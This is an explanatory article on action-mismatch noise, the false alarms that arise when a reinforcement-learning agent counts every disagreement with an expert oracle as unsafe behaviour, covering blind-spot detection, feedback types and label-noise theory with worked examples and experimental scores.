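# Action-mismatch noise: when disagreement with an oracle is mistaken for unsafe behaviour

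## Learning from an oracle where an agent is unsafe

Action-mismatch noise is an error in the feedback an artificial agent uses to learn where it is unsafe. It arises when the agent compares its choices with an expert's and counts every difference as a mistake. For example, suppose an automated car comes up behind a slow lorry on an empty motorway. An expert driver would overtake, but the car's software would slow down and stay behind. Both choices are safe, but a learning system that treats every difference as an error will mark this situation as one in which the car drives dangerously.

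The vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent is the system that acts and whose safety is in question. A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. Values show which action is best and how much worse the others are. Overtaking the lorry may have a slightly higher value than waiting behind it, because it saves a minute, but both have a far higher value than driving into it.

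The expert in the example is an oracle, meaning a source of feedback with better information than the agent has. An oracle may be a person or another machine with different sensors. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the term "action mismatch noise", defines an oracle as a pair. The first part is an acceptance rule, A(s,a), which returns 0 if action a is acceptable in state s and 1 if it is not. The second is the policy the oracle follows when it performs the task itself.

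The difficulty arises because a policy picks one action per state, while an acceptance rule can accept several. Behind the lorry, the expert's policy picks overtaking, but its acceptance rule returns 0, meaning acceptable, for both overtaking and waiting. The agent can learn from the acceptance rule whether its own action is acceptable, but from the policy it can learn only what the oracle would have done. An acceptability label is the value of A(s,a) for the agent's own action. A mismatch label is 1 when the agent's action differs from the oracle's and 0 when they agree. If the car waits, the acceptability label is 0 and the mismatch label is 1.

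### Blind spots

Ramakrishnan and her co-authors at MIT and Microsoft Research encountered the problem while studying agents that learn in a simulator and then act in the real world. A driving simulator may include turns, stops and other cars but no emergency vehicles. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, a plain-language account from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), gives the example of a driverless car that lacks the sensors to distinguish a large white car from an ambulance with flashing lights. When the ambulance turns on its siren, the car may fail to slow down and pull over.

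More practice in the simulator does not fix this, because the simulator lacks the same feature. Changing the policy does not fix it either, because the agent can attach only one action to "large white vehicle ahead". Driving on is wrong for the ambulance, and pulling over is wrong for every ordinary white car. Nor can the agent rely on its own uncertainty estimates. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), the extended journal version of the work, points out that an incomplete picture of the world makes these estimates misleading too, so the errors fall where the agent is confident.

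They therefore left the agent's policy unchanged and trained a second model, a safety predictor, to work beside it. For each observation, the predictor estimates how likely the agent's action is to be unacceptable. When the estimate is high, the agent queries the oracle for help.

The formal definition needs a distinction between states and observations. The oracle has access to the true state of the world, s. The agent receives an observation, obs(s), which leaves out some features of that state, so that several states can produce the same observation. Let π be the policy the agent learned in simulation. An observation o is then a blind spot, written B(o) = 1, if

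there is at least one real state s such that obs(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1.

In the driving case, the ambulance and the white car produce the same observation o, and π(o) is "drive on". The acceptance rule returns 0 for driving on behind the white car and 1 for driving on in front of the ambulance. One unacceptable case is enough to make o a blind spot, however rare ambulances are. The definition uses the acceptance rule, not the oracle's policy, so it doesn't matter whether the oracle would have chosen the same action as the agent.

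A safety predictor that learns B(o) from a limited number of labels will never see most observations during training. It can generalise to them only if blind spots correlate with features the agent perceives. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that they do. For example, the agent may have no feature for "emergency vehicle", but emergency vehicles may tend to have a certain size or colour. If a hidden danger had no visible correlate, labels from one part of the world would not help the predictor in another.

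### Ways of collecting feedback

Ideally, each label would show whether an observation is a blind spot, but an oracle that judges one real state at a time does not provide this. The agent sees the ambulance and the white car as the same observation, so it receives a 1 and a 0 for that observation and cannot tell why they conflict. This is state-representation noise. When the labels are based on whether the agent's action is acceptable, the noise is one-sided, because a single 1 proves that the observation is a blind spot, but no number of 0s can rule it out, since the dangerous state may not have come up yet.

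Every feedback method in the two papers has state-representation noise, because the missing feature is absent whichever method is used. Some methods also add action-mismatch noise. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare five methods, which differ in who chooses the states and what the labels record.

In a demonstration, the oracle performs the task while the agent observes. At each state, the agent compares the action it would have taken with the one the oracle took, and records a 0 for a match and a 1 for a mismatch. In the 2020 definition, a mismatch occurs when the oracle takes action a_i and the agent had planned a different action, a_j. The 2018 text prints a_i in both places, evidently by mistake. The oracle never comments on the agent's intended action, so a 1 may stand for a serious error or a harmless difference.

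A reviewed demonstration starts in the same way, but afterwards the oracle judges the agent's intended action in each mismatch. It changes the 1 to a 0 if that action would have been acceptable, so each remaining 1 marks an action the oracle judged unacceptable. The matches need no review as long as the oracle's own actions are acceptable.

With corrections, the agent performs the task under its own policy while the oracle monitors it. If the agent takes an unacceptable action, the oracle stops it and specifies another. The agent then continues until the next interruption or the end of the task. The oracle thus implicitly labels the acceptability of each action, with 1 for an interruption and 0 for no interruption.

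The two remaining methods draw states at random from the real world and give each either an acceptability label or a mismatch label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede in the 2018 paper that this is unrealistic, since a person would not give feedback at randomly chosen moments, but the random draws serve as a baseline. They remove the bias that arises when someone performs a task, because each state then follows from the one before and the run reaches only the parts of the world that the performer's policy leads to.

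| Feedback | Who or what chooses the states | What the label records | State-representation noise | Action-mismatch noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The oracle, by acting | Match or mismatch | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewed demonstration | The oracle, by acting | Acceptability | Yes | No |
| Correction | The agent, by acting, until the oracle intervenes | Acceptability | Yes | No |
| Random states, mismatch labels | Chance | Match or mismatch | Yes | Yes |
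| Random states, acceptability labels | Chance | Acceptability | Yes | No |

Demonstrations and reviewed demonstrations cover the same states and differ only in their labels, so any difference in their results must come from action-mismatch noise or its removal. Reviewed demonstrations and corrections both use acceptability labels but cover different states. In no run does the agent choose the states while the oracle only names the action it would have taken, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of mismatch labels in states the agent reaches by itself.

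The argument for using mismatch labels, despite their obvious weakness, is that they take less human effort to collect. Corrections require an overseer to watch the agent constantly. For a demonstration, the expert only has to do the task, and the agent compares its own actions with the expert's. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore expect demonstrations to be easier to obtain, though they did not measure the effort of real people.

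### The two test games

The experiments use modified versions of two simple video games. For each game, the agent learned its policy in one version, which represented the simulator. It then acted in another version, which represented the real world and contained a feature the agent could not observe.

In Catcher, fruit falls straight down the screen from a random position at constant speed, and the agent moves a paddle left or right along the bottom or keeps it still. The agent observes the paddle's horizontal position, x_p, and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions, x_f and y_f. In the simulator, the reward is W − |x_p − x_f|, where W is the width of the screen, so the agent learns to get under every fruit. In the real-world version, the left half of the screen works the same way, but on the right half a fruit is ordinary with probability p and "bad" with probability 1 − p. For a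 bad fruit, the reward is |x_p − x_f|, which grows with distance, with an additional −100 if the paddle is directly beneath the fruit. The agent can't observe the type of fruit, so it moves towards good and bad fruit alike. However, it does observe the fruit's position, and because bad fruit falls only on the right, a safety predictor can use position as the visible correlate.

As with the lorry, some disagreement here is harmless. When a bad fruit is falling far away from the paddle, the oracle moves further away while the agent moves closer. At that distance, a step in the wrong direction does little damage, so an oracle that objects only to serious errors will accept it. Near the fruit, the same disagreement leads to the −100 reward, but a mismatch label is 1 in both cases.

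In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes by moving up or by doing nothing and letting gravity pull it down. It observes the heights of the top pipe, the bottom pipe and the bird, the bird's velocity, and the horizontal distance to the pipe. It gains 10 points for passing a pipe, loses 10 for a crash, and earns 0.1 whenever it is above a certain height, so it learns to fly high and swoop down for the low gaps. In the real-world version, the pipes are made of steel or copper, but the agent cannot observe which. It should fly as before around steel pipes. Copper pipes close to the ground can cause heavy wind, so around those it earns 0.1 for flying low and loses 100 for flying high.

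The type of feedback determines which parts of these games the agent learns about. During demonstrations in Catcher, the oracle keeps away from bad fruit, so the labels come from states at a safe distance. Under corrections, the agent heads for the fruit until the oracle stops it, so the labels come from states closer to it. In Flappy Bird, the bird stays low in front of a copper pipe throughout a demonstration, but under corrections it climbs somewhat before the oracle steps in.

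Neither paper used human feedback. Each oracle was a separate agent trained on the real-world version of the game with the hidden feature visible. Its policy supplied the demonstrations, and an action counted as acceptable if the oracle's value for it was close enough to that of the best action. This method gives an exact record of which mismatches are harmless, which a study with people could not easily match, but it also means the published figures come from consistent, tireless oracles in two small games. Ramakrishnan and colleagues left tests with human users to future work and expected them to bring smaller samples and new kinds of noise, such as corrections delayed by slow human reflexes.

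### What later research took up

People did take part in a follow-up by some of the same researchers, but in the opposite role. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, asked participants to study a menu and prepare its dishes from memory in a kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. Here the humans were the flawed actors. An observer with full knowledge of the task inferred which features they could not perceive, and separated the resulting errors from ordinary slips such as a forgotten ingredient. The observer had an acceptance rule and labels that marked actual errors, so action-mismatch noise did not enter. (Readers who compare the papers should note that the 2021 acceptance rule uses the reverse code, with 1 for acceptable.)

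Research on negative side effects, the unintended damage an agent causes while carrying out its task, also uses the different forms of oracle feedback. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. The robot can learn about such damage from penalty signals, approval of its actions, corrections or demonstrations.

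The closest descendant is "Demo-Action Mismatch", one of several feedback formats that a robot can request in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024). The human demonstrates a safe action, the robot compares it with its own policy, and every mismatch labels the robot's action "unacceptable". The paper cites the 2020 work but treats these labels as correct, under a stated assumption that human feedback is accurate whenever it is available. Yet its simulated human chooses among all the safe actions in a state, with a preference for those of higher value. When a state has two safe actions, the human will sometimes demonstrate one while the robot's policy chooses the other. Under the paper's rules, the robot's safe action then receives a penalty of 10, the same as for a severe side effect, when the correct penalty is 0.

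In these simulations, corrections reduced side effects with less feedback than the other formats, while Demo-Action Mismatch was less effective but required less of the human. This is consistent with false alarms doing harm, but it does not establish that they were the cause, because corrections also cover different states. Corrections in this paper also have a similar flaw, since after an interruption the robot assumes that every action except the one the human supplied is unacceptable. In a box-pushing task, the robot did better when Demo-Action Mismatch came before corrections, but in a task with breakable vases, where some damage was unavoidable, it did better with the reverse order.

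## How a mismatch becomes a false alarm, and how this differs from label noise

A mismatch label is produced mechanically, without anyone judging the agent's action. For example, a Catcher demonstration may reach a state s in which a bad fruit is falling far from the paddle. The agent receives only the observation o = obs(s) and computes the action it would take, a = π(o), which is to move towards the fruit. The oracle's action, b, is to move away. The agent compares a with b and, because they differ, records a 1. It stores this label under o because it has no access to s.

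For an oracle that objects only to serious errors, A(s,a) is 0 at that distance. The 1 is therefore a false alarm, even though the agent read the positions correctly, the oracle acted well and the comparison was accurate.

### Why the errors run one way

Suppose the oracle never takes an unacceptable action, so A(s,b) = 0 in every state. If the agent's action is unacceptable, then A(s,a) = 1. The acceptance rule cannot return both 0 and 1 for the same action in the same state, so a and b must differ, and the label is 1. Every unacceptable action therefore produces a mismatch, and a match proves that the agent's action was acceptable. As long as the agent observes the full state, the only possible error is a false alarm, which is a label of 1 for an acceptable action.

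The argument requires only that the oracle's actions be acceptable, not that they be optimal. In a later experiment, Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced the oracle that always takes the best action with one that picks at random among the acceptable ones. This oracle disagreed with the agent more often and so caused more false alarms, but a match still meant that the agent's action was acceptable.

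The argument fails if the oracle makes mistakes. If a driving instructor and the car's software overlook the same stop sign, their actions match and the label is 0, although both actions are dangerous. Such a miss requires both to make the same mistake. Suppose there are four possible actions, and in 10% of cases the oracle replaces its intended action with one of the other three at random. When the agent's action is unacceptable, the oracle will match it about 3.3% of the time. If the oracle's mistakes and the agent's have a common cause, such as a confusing junction, the rate can approach 10%. The oracle's mistakes also add false alarms, because the agent may do the right thing when the oracle does not.

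Even a faultless oracle can cause misses if every available action does some harm. When all of the robot's actions have side effects, the human giving corrections in Anand and Saisubramanian's work names the action with the mildest ones. If a demonstrator follows the same rule and the robot's policy agrees, the robot will record a harmful action as acceptable. This can't happen in a fully observed state in the blind-spot experiments, because their acceptance rule compares each action with the best one available, and the best action always passes.

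### How many mismatches are real errors

Even if the errors all run one way, they can outnumber the real dangers. Let q be the share of states in which the agent's action is unacceptable, and let f be the chance of a mismatch when its action is acceptable. If the oracle always acts acceptably, every unacceptable action gives a mismatch, which accounts for a share q of all labels. Acceptable actions make up the remaining 1 − q, and a fraction f of them also give mismatches. The total share of mismatches is q + (1 − q)f, and the proportion of these that are real errors is

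q / (q + (1 − q)f).

Suppose an agent acts unacceptably in 5% of 1,000 labelled states, and f is 0.3. All 50 unacceptable actions give mismatches, but so do 285 of the 950 acceptable ones. Only 50 of the 335 mismatches, about 15%, are real errors. If f is 0.05 instead, there are about 48 false alarms, and about 51% of the mismatches are real errors. The table gives the proportion for other values.

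| Share of states with an unacceptable action (q) | f = 5% | f = 30% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 3% | 2% |
| 5% | 51% | 15% | 10% |
| 20% | 83% | 45% | 33% |

The same relation is simpler in terms of odds. Before the comparison, the odds that the agent's action is unacceptable are q to 1 − q, and a mismatch multiplies them by 1/f. At f = 0.5, a mismatch only doubles the odds. For a mismatch to be more likely a real error than not, f must be below q/(1 − q), which is close to q when q is small, so harmless disagreement has to be about as rare as the unacceptable actions the agent is trying to detect.

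Mismatches therefore become weaker evidence as the agent improves. Better training lowers q, but it need not lower f, since a competent agent may still wait behind the lorry. q may also be lower in the demonstration data than in the states the agent would reach by itself, because an oracle that keeps well away from danger visits few states in which the agent's action would be unacceptable.

The agent also cannot infer its error rate by counting mismatches. In the example above, 33.5% of the labels are 1s. The count would be the same if the agent erred in 33.5% of states and never disagreed harmlessly, or if it never erred and disagreed harmlessly in 33.5% of states. Without some knowledge of f, the mismatch rate gives only an upper limit on q.

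### How often two acceptable choices differ

The value of f depends on how the agent and the oracle choose when they have several acceptable actions. Consider a single state in which the agent picks acceptable action a with probability p(a) and the oracle picks it with probability r(a), independently of the agent. The chance that both pick this particular action is p(a)r(a). Adding these products over all acceptable actions gives the chance of a match, so

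f = 1 − Σ p(a)r(a).

If the oracle chooses evenly among k acceptable actions, r(a) is 1/k for each. The values of p(a) add up to 1, so the sum is also 1/k whatever the agent prefers, and f = 1 − 1/k. This gives 0 for one acceptable action, 50% for two and 67% for three. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' oracle chooses randomly in this way. Catcher has three actions, so wherever all three are acceptable, that oracle disagrees with the agent two times out of three. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, k is effectively unlimited and two choices almost never match exactly, so anyone using mismatch labels must first decide how close two actions have to be to count as the same.

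When the oracle prefers some safe actions to others, f also depends on which ones the agent prefers. Anand and Saisubramanian's simulated human picks each safe action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value. If a state has two safe actions whose values differ by 1, this human picks the better one about 73% of the time. A robot that always takes the better action then has an f of 27%, and one that always takes the other has an f of 73%, although neither robot does anything unsafe.

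If both policies are deterministic, f is either 0 or 1 in each state. An average f of 0.3 then means that the agent and the oracle always differ in 30% of the safe states and never differ in the other 70%. Real errors still make up 15% of mismatches, as they would if f were 0.3 in every safe state, because the formula uses only the average. But the two cases differ greatly in what an agent can learn from more labels, and this is the main contrast with ordinary label noise.

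### Wrong labels and the wrong question

Label noise usually means that a label gives the wrong answer to the question the learner is being trained to answer. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced a simple model of it, illustrated with a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. A thorough search determines whether each traveller is labelled a smuggler, but it occasionally misses a hidden stash or finds someone else's contraband in an innocent traveller's luggage. In the model, each label is wrong independently with the same probability η, which must be below 1/2 because at 1/2 the labels carry no information.

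Angluin and Laird's remedy is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that misclassifies a share d of travellers disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The expected rate of disagreement is d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η, which equals η + d(1 − 2η). Because η is below 1/2, this is lowest when d is 0. With enough labels, the correct rule therefore disagrees with the fewest, although finding it can take a lot of computation.

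This remedy fails when the mismatch labels come from two deterministic policies. With q = 0.05 and f = 0.3, the correct safety rule marks 5% of states as dangerous and disagrees with 28.5% of the labels, while a rule that marks every state where the agent and the oracle differ matches all of them. Training will therefore produce the second rule, and more data will only make the learner more confident in it. The labels are still accurate. In the motorway drive, the expert did overtake the lorry and the car would have waited. That label becomes noise only when a learner uses it to decide whether waiting was unacceptable.

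Repeating labels helps to correct random label noise but not a consistent action mismatch. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five labels is wrong only when at least three of them are, which happens about 0.9% of the time. With nine labels, the figure is about 0.09%. But in a safe state where two deterministic policies choose different actions, every label is 1, however many are collected. Ramakrishnan and colleagues observed this when they cut short the agent's training in the simulator. In many safe states, the agent always took an inferior but acceptable action and the oracle always took the best one, so these states never produced a "safe" label. Their statistical method, the Dawid-Skene algorithm, could not identify them as safe.

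Repeated labels help if the oracle varies its choices, but not if the agent takes a majority vote. Suppose a fully observed state has three acceptable actions, the agent always intends the same one, and the oracle chooses evenly among them. Each label is then a 1 (a mismatch) with probability 2/3. The majority of five labels is wrong 79% of the time, and more labels make the error more likely. A single match proves that the agent's action is acceptable, so the agent can instead clear the state at the first 0. Five labels contain no 0 only 13% of the time.

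Later models of label noise come closer to this one-sided pattern. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues study class-conditional noise, in which labels for the two true classes have different error rates that must add up to less than 1. (Learning from positive and unlabelled examples can be treated as a case of it.) For mismatch labels, the error rate is 0 when the agent's action is unacceptable and f when it is acceptable, so the condition holds for any f below 1. To correct for the noise, the learner should mark a state as dangerous when more than (1 + f)/2 of its labels are 1s, rather than more than half. For f = 0.3 this threshold is 65%, halfway between the 30% mismatch rate of a safe state and the 100% rate of a dangerous one. Using corrections based on this theory, Natarajan and colleagues achieved over 88% accuracy on one artificial data set after corrupting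 40% of the labels.

This correction assumes that f is the same in every safe state. If f is instead an average over safe states whose individual mismatch rates are either 0 or 1, some safe states have a mismatch rate of 100%, which is above any threshold the learner could set.

A model with an error rate that varies by case fits better. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, calls this instance-dependent noise and treats the chance of a wrong label as depending on both the true class and the features of the case. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) gives the example of a blurred image, which people are more likely to mislabel than a sharp one. Action-mismatch noise also varies by case, but while images are mislabelled because they are hard to judge, harmless mismatches are most common in easy cases, where several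 actions would do.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a broad range of such noise preserves the ranking of cases by how likely they are to be positive. That ranking would be enough for a safety predictor to decide which states to prioritise. But a safe state in which the two policies always differ has the same mismatch rate as a dangerous one, so the labels alone cannot rank one above the other.

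Some guarantees hold for any pattern of errors, but only when errors are rare. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, when an adversary chooses the errors, no method for a wide class of problems can guarantee an error rate at or below the share of corrupted examples. If 28.5% of labels are false alarms, a guarantee that covers any pattern of errors is useless for finding the 5% of states that are dangerous, because a predictor that called every state safe would be wrong only 5% of the time.

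### Experts who make mistakes

Real experts make mistakes, and research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy demonstrated behaviour, usually represents these as departures from one right action. *USN* (Yu, Han and Tsang, 2024) describes recorded driving scenes that amateurs label with one of four commands: continue, left, straight or right. An amateur may choose the wrong one at a confusing junction. To simulate such mistakes, *USN* replaces some of an expert's actions, at rates from 10% to 50% in its first tests. In one version, the replacement is equally likely to be any other action. In another, it is always a particular similar action. In a third, both the error rate and the replacement depend on the state.

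In all of these versions, any action other than the expert's counts as noise, even if it is harmless. This matters little for imitation, where the learner needs only one good action per state. A safety predictor trained on the same assumption would count every harmless alternative as an error. Yu and colleagues' method for finding bad labels would probably not catch these false alarms. It flags labels that the model fits poorly, because neural networks tend to learn the clean majority of the data first and memorise the errors later. If two fixed policies always differ in the same places, their mismatches form a regular pattern, which a network could learn as easily as the real dangers.

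Theories of noisy experts make the same assumption. In *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning*, Hanneke, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a learner that can ask an expert for the optimal action in the current state. The learner may act without asking only if its own action is guaranteed to be optimal, and the aim is to ask as seldom as possible. They extend the theory to imperfect experts by borrowing two conditions from research on classification, Massart noise and Tsybakov noise. For two possible labels, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states the Massart condition as |η(x) − 1/2| ≥ τ₀, where η(x) is now the probability that case x receives the label 1, and τ₀ is a fixed positive number. With τ₀ = 0.1, the labels for each case must split at least 60 to 40, so enough repetitions will reveal the right one. Tsybakov noise allows splits closer to even but limits how common they are.

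Now suppose the expert behind the lorry overtakes half the time and waits the other half, and that the car would be safe either way. The expert has made no mistake. But if we treat these responses as noisy reports of one correct action, they violate the Massart condition and look like the coin tosses from which nobody could learn anything. If we assume one correct action per state, we cannot distinguish an expert who doesn't know what to do from one who knows that it doesn't matter. That may be a reasonable simplification for a learner that must act optimally, but not for one that must identify where it is unsafe, because that learner has to tell the two experts apart.

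### When the "safe" labels are the unreliable ones

State-representation noise is the reverse of action-mismatch noise, because with acceptability labels the 0s are the ones that can mislead. The 0 that the agent receives behind an ordinary white car is correct for the state but wrong for the observation, because the agent would observe the same thing behind an ambulance.

The rarer the dangerous state, the longer this error lasts. Suppose one in a hundred large white vehicles is an ambulance with its siren on, and the agent meets them at random. The chance that 50 encounters include no such ambulance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and it falls below 5% only after about 300 encounters. Repetition does work here, though slowly, because each encounter is a new draw from the states that share the observation. It fails if the feedback never covers the dangerous state, for example because the oracle's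 own route avoids it.

Mismatch labels combine both kinds of error, so neither a 0 nor a 1 proves anything about an observation. Suppose "large white vehicle ahead" has received the labels 0, 0, 1 and 0. If these are acceptability labels, the single 1 proves that the agent acted unacceptably at least once, but if they are mismatch labels, the expert may only have changed lanes behind an ordinary car. This is why Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat a 1 as conclusive only for feedback without action-mismatch noise.

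The two errors can cancel out. If the expert changes lanes behind an ordinary white car where driving on would also have been fine, the label of 1 is a false alarm for that state. But the observation is a blind spot because of the ambulances, so the label is right about the observation by accident. The calculation of real errors among mismatches therefore applies to states and does not carry over directly to observations, because a blind spot can also produce matches.

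The two kinds of noise also need different remedies. A siren detector would let the car tell ambulances from other white vehicles, so their labels would no longer conflict. It would not change the label the car gets when it is behind the lorry, because the car already perceives everything that matters there. Correcting that label requires evidence about whether the car's choice to wait was acceptable.

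## What changes when the oracle is strict or lenient

A dispatcher who wants the fastest possible journey may object to waiting behind the lorry, but an examiner who cares only about collisions will not. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call an oracle strict if it accepts only the best action, and lenient if it rejects only actions with much lower values than the best one. The oracle's strictness determines how many mismatches are false alarms and, with some kinds of feedback, which parts of the world the agent learns about.

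### Setting the cutoff

The simulated oracles in Catcher and Flappy Bird judge an action by its value loss, which is the value of the best action in that state minus the value of the action in question. To set a standard, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the oracle's own values to compute the value loss of every non-optimal action in every state. They then sorted the losses from smallest to largest and cut the list at a chosen percentile, p. The loss at that point is the cutoff, δ. If a* is the best action in state s, the acceptance rule is

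A(s,a) = 0 if Q(s,a*) − Q(s,a) < δ, and 1 otherwise.

The lenient oracle used the 95th percentile in Catcher and the 70th in Flappy Bird. According to the 2020 extension, these percentiles gave rules that made intuitive sense for each game, such as not getting too close to a bad fruit. The strict oracle had no percentile and simply accepted the optimal action alone. (A cutoff of 0 would not have worked, because the best action has a loss of exactly 0, which is not below 0.)

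At these percentiles, the oracle accepts every action in most states. Flappy Bird has two actions, so each state adds one loss to the list, and the lenient oracle accepts both actions in about 70% of states. Catcher has three actions, so each state adds two losses. The oracle rejects the largest 5% of these losses, which come from at most 10% of states, so it accepts all three actions in at least 90% of states.

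A percentile ranks mistakes but does not measure how serious they are. In a game with 1,000 possible mistakes, where 900 lose less than 1 point each and 100 lose about 100 points each, a cutoff at the 95th percentile falls in the middle of the serious mistakes, so the oracle accepts about half of them. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) avoids this by setting the threshold directly in units of value. Its simulated overseer stops the agent whenever an action's value loss exceeds a number B. But choosing B requires knowing enough about the scale of the rewards.

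If a state has three actions worth 10, 9.5 and −90, their losses are 0, 0.5 and 100. A cutoff of 0.1 accepts only the best action, while a cutoff of 5 also accepts the one worth 9.5. The oracle takes the action worth 10 in both cases, because the cutoff affects only how it judges other actions.

If the agent intends to take the action worth 9.5, the mismatch label is 1, which is correct when the cutoff is 0.1 and a false alarm when it is 5. If the agent intends to take the action worth −90, the label is correct under both cutoffs. Under a cutoff of 150, even that label would count as a false alarm, although the action loses 100 points. A low false-alarm rate is therefore a good sign only if the cutoff is sensible.

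### The same demonstrations under two standards

The same is true across a whole set of demonstrations. If the oracle keeps the same policy but applies a more lenient standard, it still visits the same states and takes the same actions, so the mismatch labels don't change. But the new standard changes which of the agent's actions are unacceptable, so it also changes which labels are correct.

Suppose the demonstrations cover 100 fully observed states and the agent disagrees with the oracle in 30 of them. Under a strict standard, with no ties for the best action, all 30 disagreements are errors. Under a lenient standard, perhaps only 6 are. All 30 disagreements are still labelled 1, but 24 of those labels are now false.

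Let m be the share of states with a mismatch, here 30%, and let q again be the share with an unacceptable action. The proportion of mismatches that are real errors is q/m. Leniency lowers q from 30% to 6% but does not change m, so this proportion falls from 100% to 20%. It also raises f, the chance of a mismatch when the agent's action is acceptable, from 0 to 24/94, or about 26%.

Demonstrations don't reveal the oracle's cutoff, because a strict and a lenient oracle with the same policy produce identical ones. This matters when people have different standards. In their work on side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues treat tolerance as specific to each user and include it in the definition of the penalty. They note that a user may prefer to tolerate some dirt on the rug if the robot would need ten times as long to push its box around it. A user who disagrees could give the same demonstration.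 If the robot then crossed the rug, the mismatch would be a false alarm for the first user and a real error for the second.

If the agent's designers adopted the strict standard, the labels would be correct, but only because "unacceptable" would now mean "not the best". The car would learn to ask for help behind every slow lorry, and the predictor would be right each time under that standard. Raising the cutoff can only remove actions from the unacceptable set, so every blind spot under a lenient standard is also one under a strict standard. A perfect predictor of strict blind spots would therefore miss no serious danger, but the serious cases could be hard to pick out among the trivial ones.

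Even a strict standard leaves some noise if two actions are tied for best. When the Catcher paddle is against the edge of the screen, staying still and pushing further into the edge may have the same result. If the oracle does one and the agent would do the other, the label is 1 although both actions are optimal. With learned values, exact ties are unlikely because small estimation errors will separate them. A strict oracle might then reject one of two equally good actions because its estimated value is 9.99 instead of 10. In that case the mismatch label agrees with the acceptance rule, but the rule wrongly rejects an optimal action.

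### When leniency changes the data

Acceptability labels depend on the oracle's standard. In a reviewed demonstration, the lenient oracle would change the labels on 24 of the 30 mismatches to 0 and leave the other 6 at 1. The states would stay the same because the review comes after the task.

The oracle's strictness matters more for corrections, because each judgement affects what happens next. A strict oracle interrupts whenever the agent departs from the best action, and substitutes the best one. The run then follows the oracle's own path, so except where actions tie for best, corrections produce the same states and labels as a demonstration from the same starting point. A lenient oracle lets small departures pass, any of which can take the agent into states that no demonstration would reach.

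For example, suppose a bad fruit starts to fall six steps to the side of the paddle, and the agent tries to move towards it. A strict oracle labels this 1 and moves the paddle to seven steps away, where the agent tries again and gets another 1. All the labels come from a safe distance. A lenient oracle might let the paddle come within two steps of the fruit but no closer. The agent then gets 0s at six, five, four and three steps, and a 1 when it tries to move closer than two. The oracle pushes it back to three, it returns to two, and the labels collect around the point where the danger begins. There are still no labels from directly beneath the fruit, because the oracle never lets the agent get there.

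| Feedback | Effect of leniency on the states covered | Effect of leniency on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | None | None, but more of the 1s are false |
| Reviewed demonstration | None | Some 1s become 0s |
| Correction | The agent gets closer to danger | 1s mark only serious errors |
| Random states, mismatch labels | None | None, but more of the 1s are false |
| Random states, acceptability labels | None | Some 1s become 0s |

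Leniency is a drawback if the agent uses interruptions to learn the task itself. Pronovost and colleagues studied this with overseers who can only press an emergency stop. If the best policy is deterministic and the overseer stops every deviation from it, only that policy avoids all interruptions. As B rises, more policies avoid them, including some that never complete the task. In a simulated lunar landing, the overseer intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interruptions learned to stay away from the ground, while one whose training also drew on its earlier policy learned to land.

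A safety predictor serves a different purpose, so this doesn't justify preferring strict oracles for it. Hovering is a failure if the aim is to land, but it may be acceptable to an overseer who cares only about crashes. The predictor must identify the point at which the agent's own action becomes unsafe, and lenient corrections provide labels close to that point.

The lunar overseer also differs from the one in Catcher by acting only in safety-critical states. Pronovost and colleagues included such overseers because a person may be quick to intervene near danger and relaxed elsewhere, which a single cutoff for the whole game does not capture. Like the Catcher oracles, these overseers were simulated, and *Q-OIL* (2026) cautions that methods optimised for a simulated overseer may not transfer to real users.

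### Scores in Catcher

To find out how well the predictors identified blind spots, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged observations that are really blind spots, and recall is the share of real blind spots that the predictor flags. The standard formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that finds no blind spots scores 0. The score ignores safe observations that the predictor leaves unflagged, so it is more informative than accuracy when blind spots are rare.

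The table gives the scores for each type of feedback. Scores on "seen" observations, which appeared in the feedback, measure how well the method recovered the truth from noisy labels. Scores on "unseen" observations, which did not, measure how well the predictor generalised.

| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, acceptability labels | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
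| Random states, mismatch labels | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Reviewed demonstration | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstration | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Correction | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

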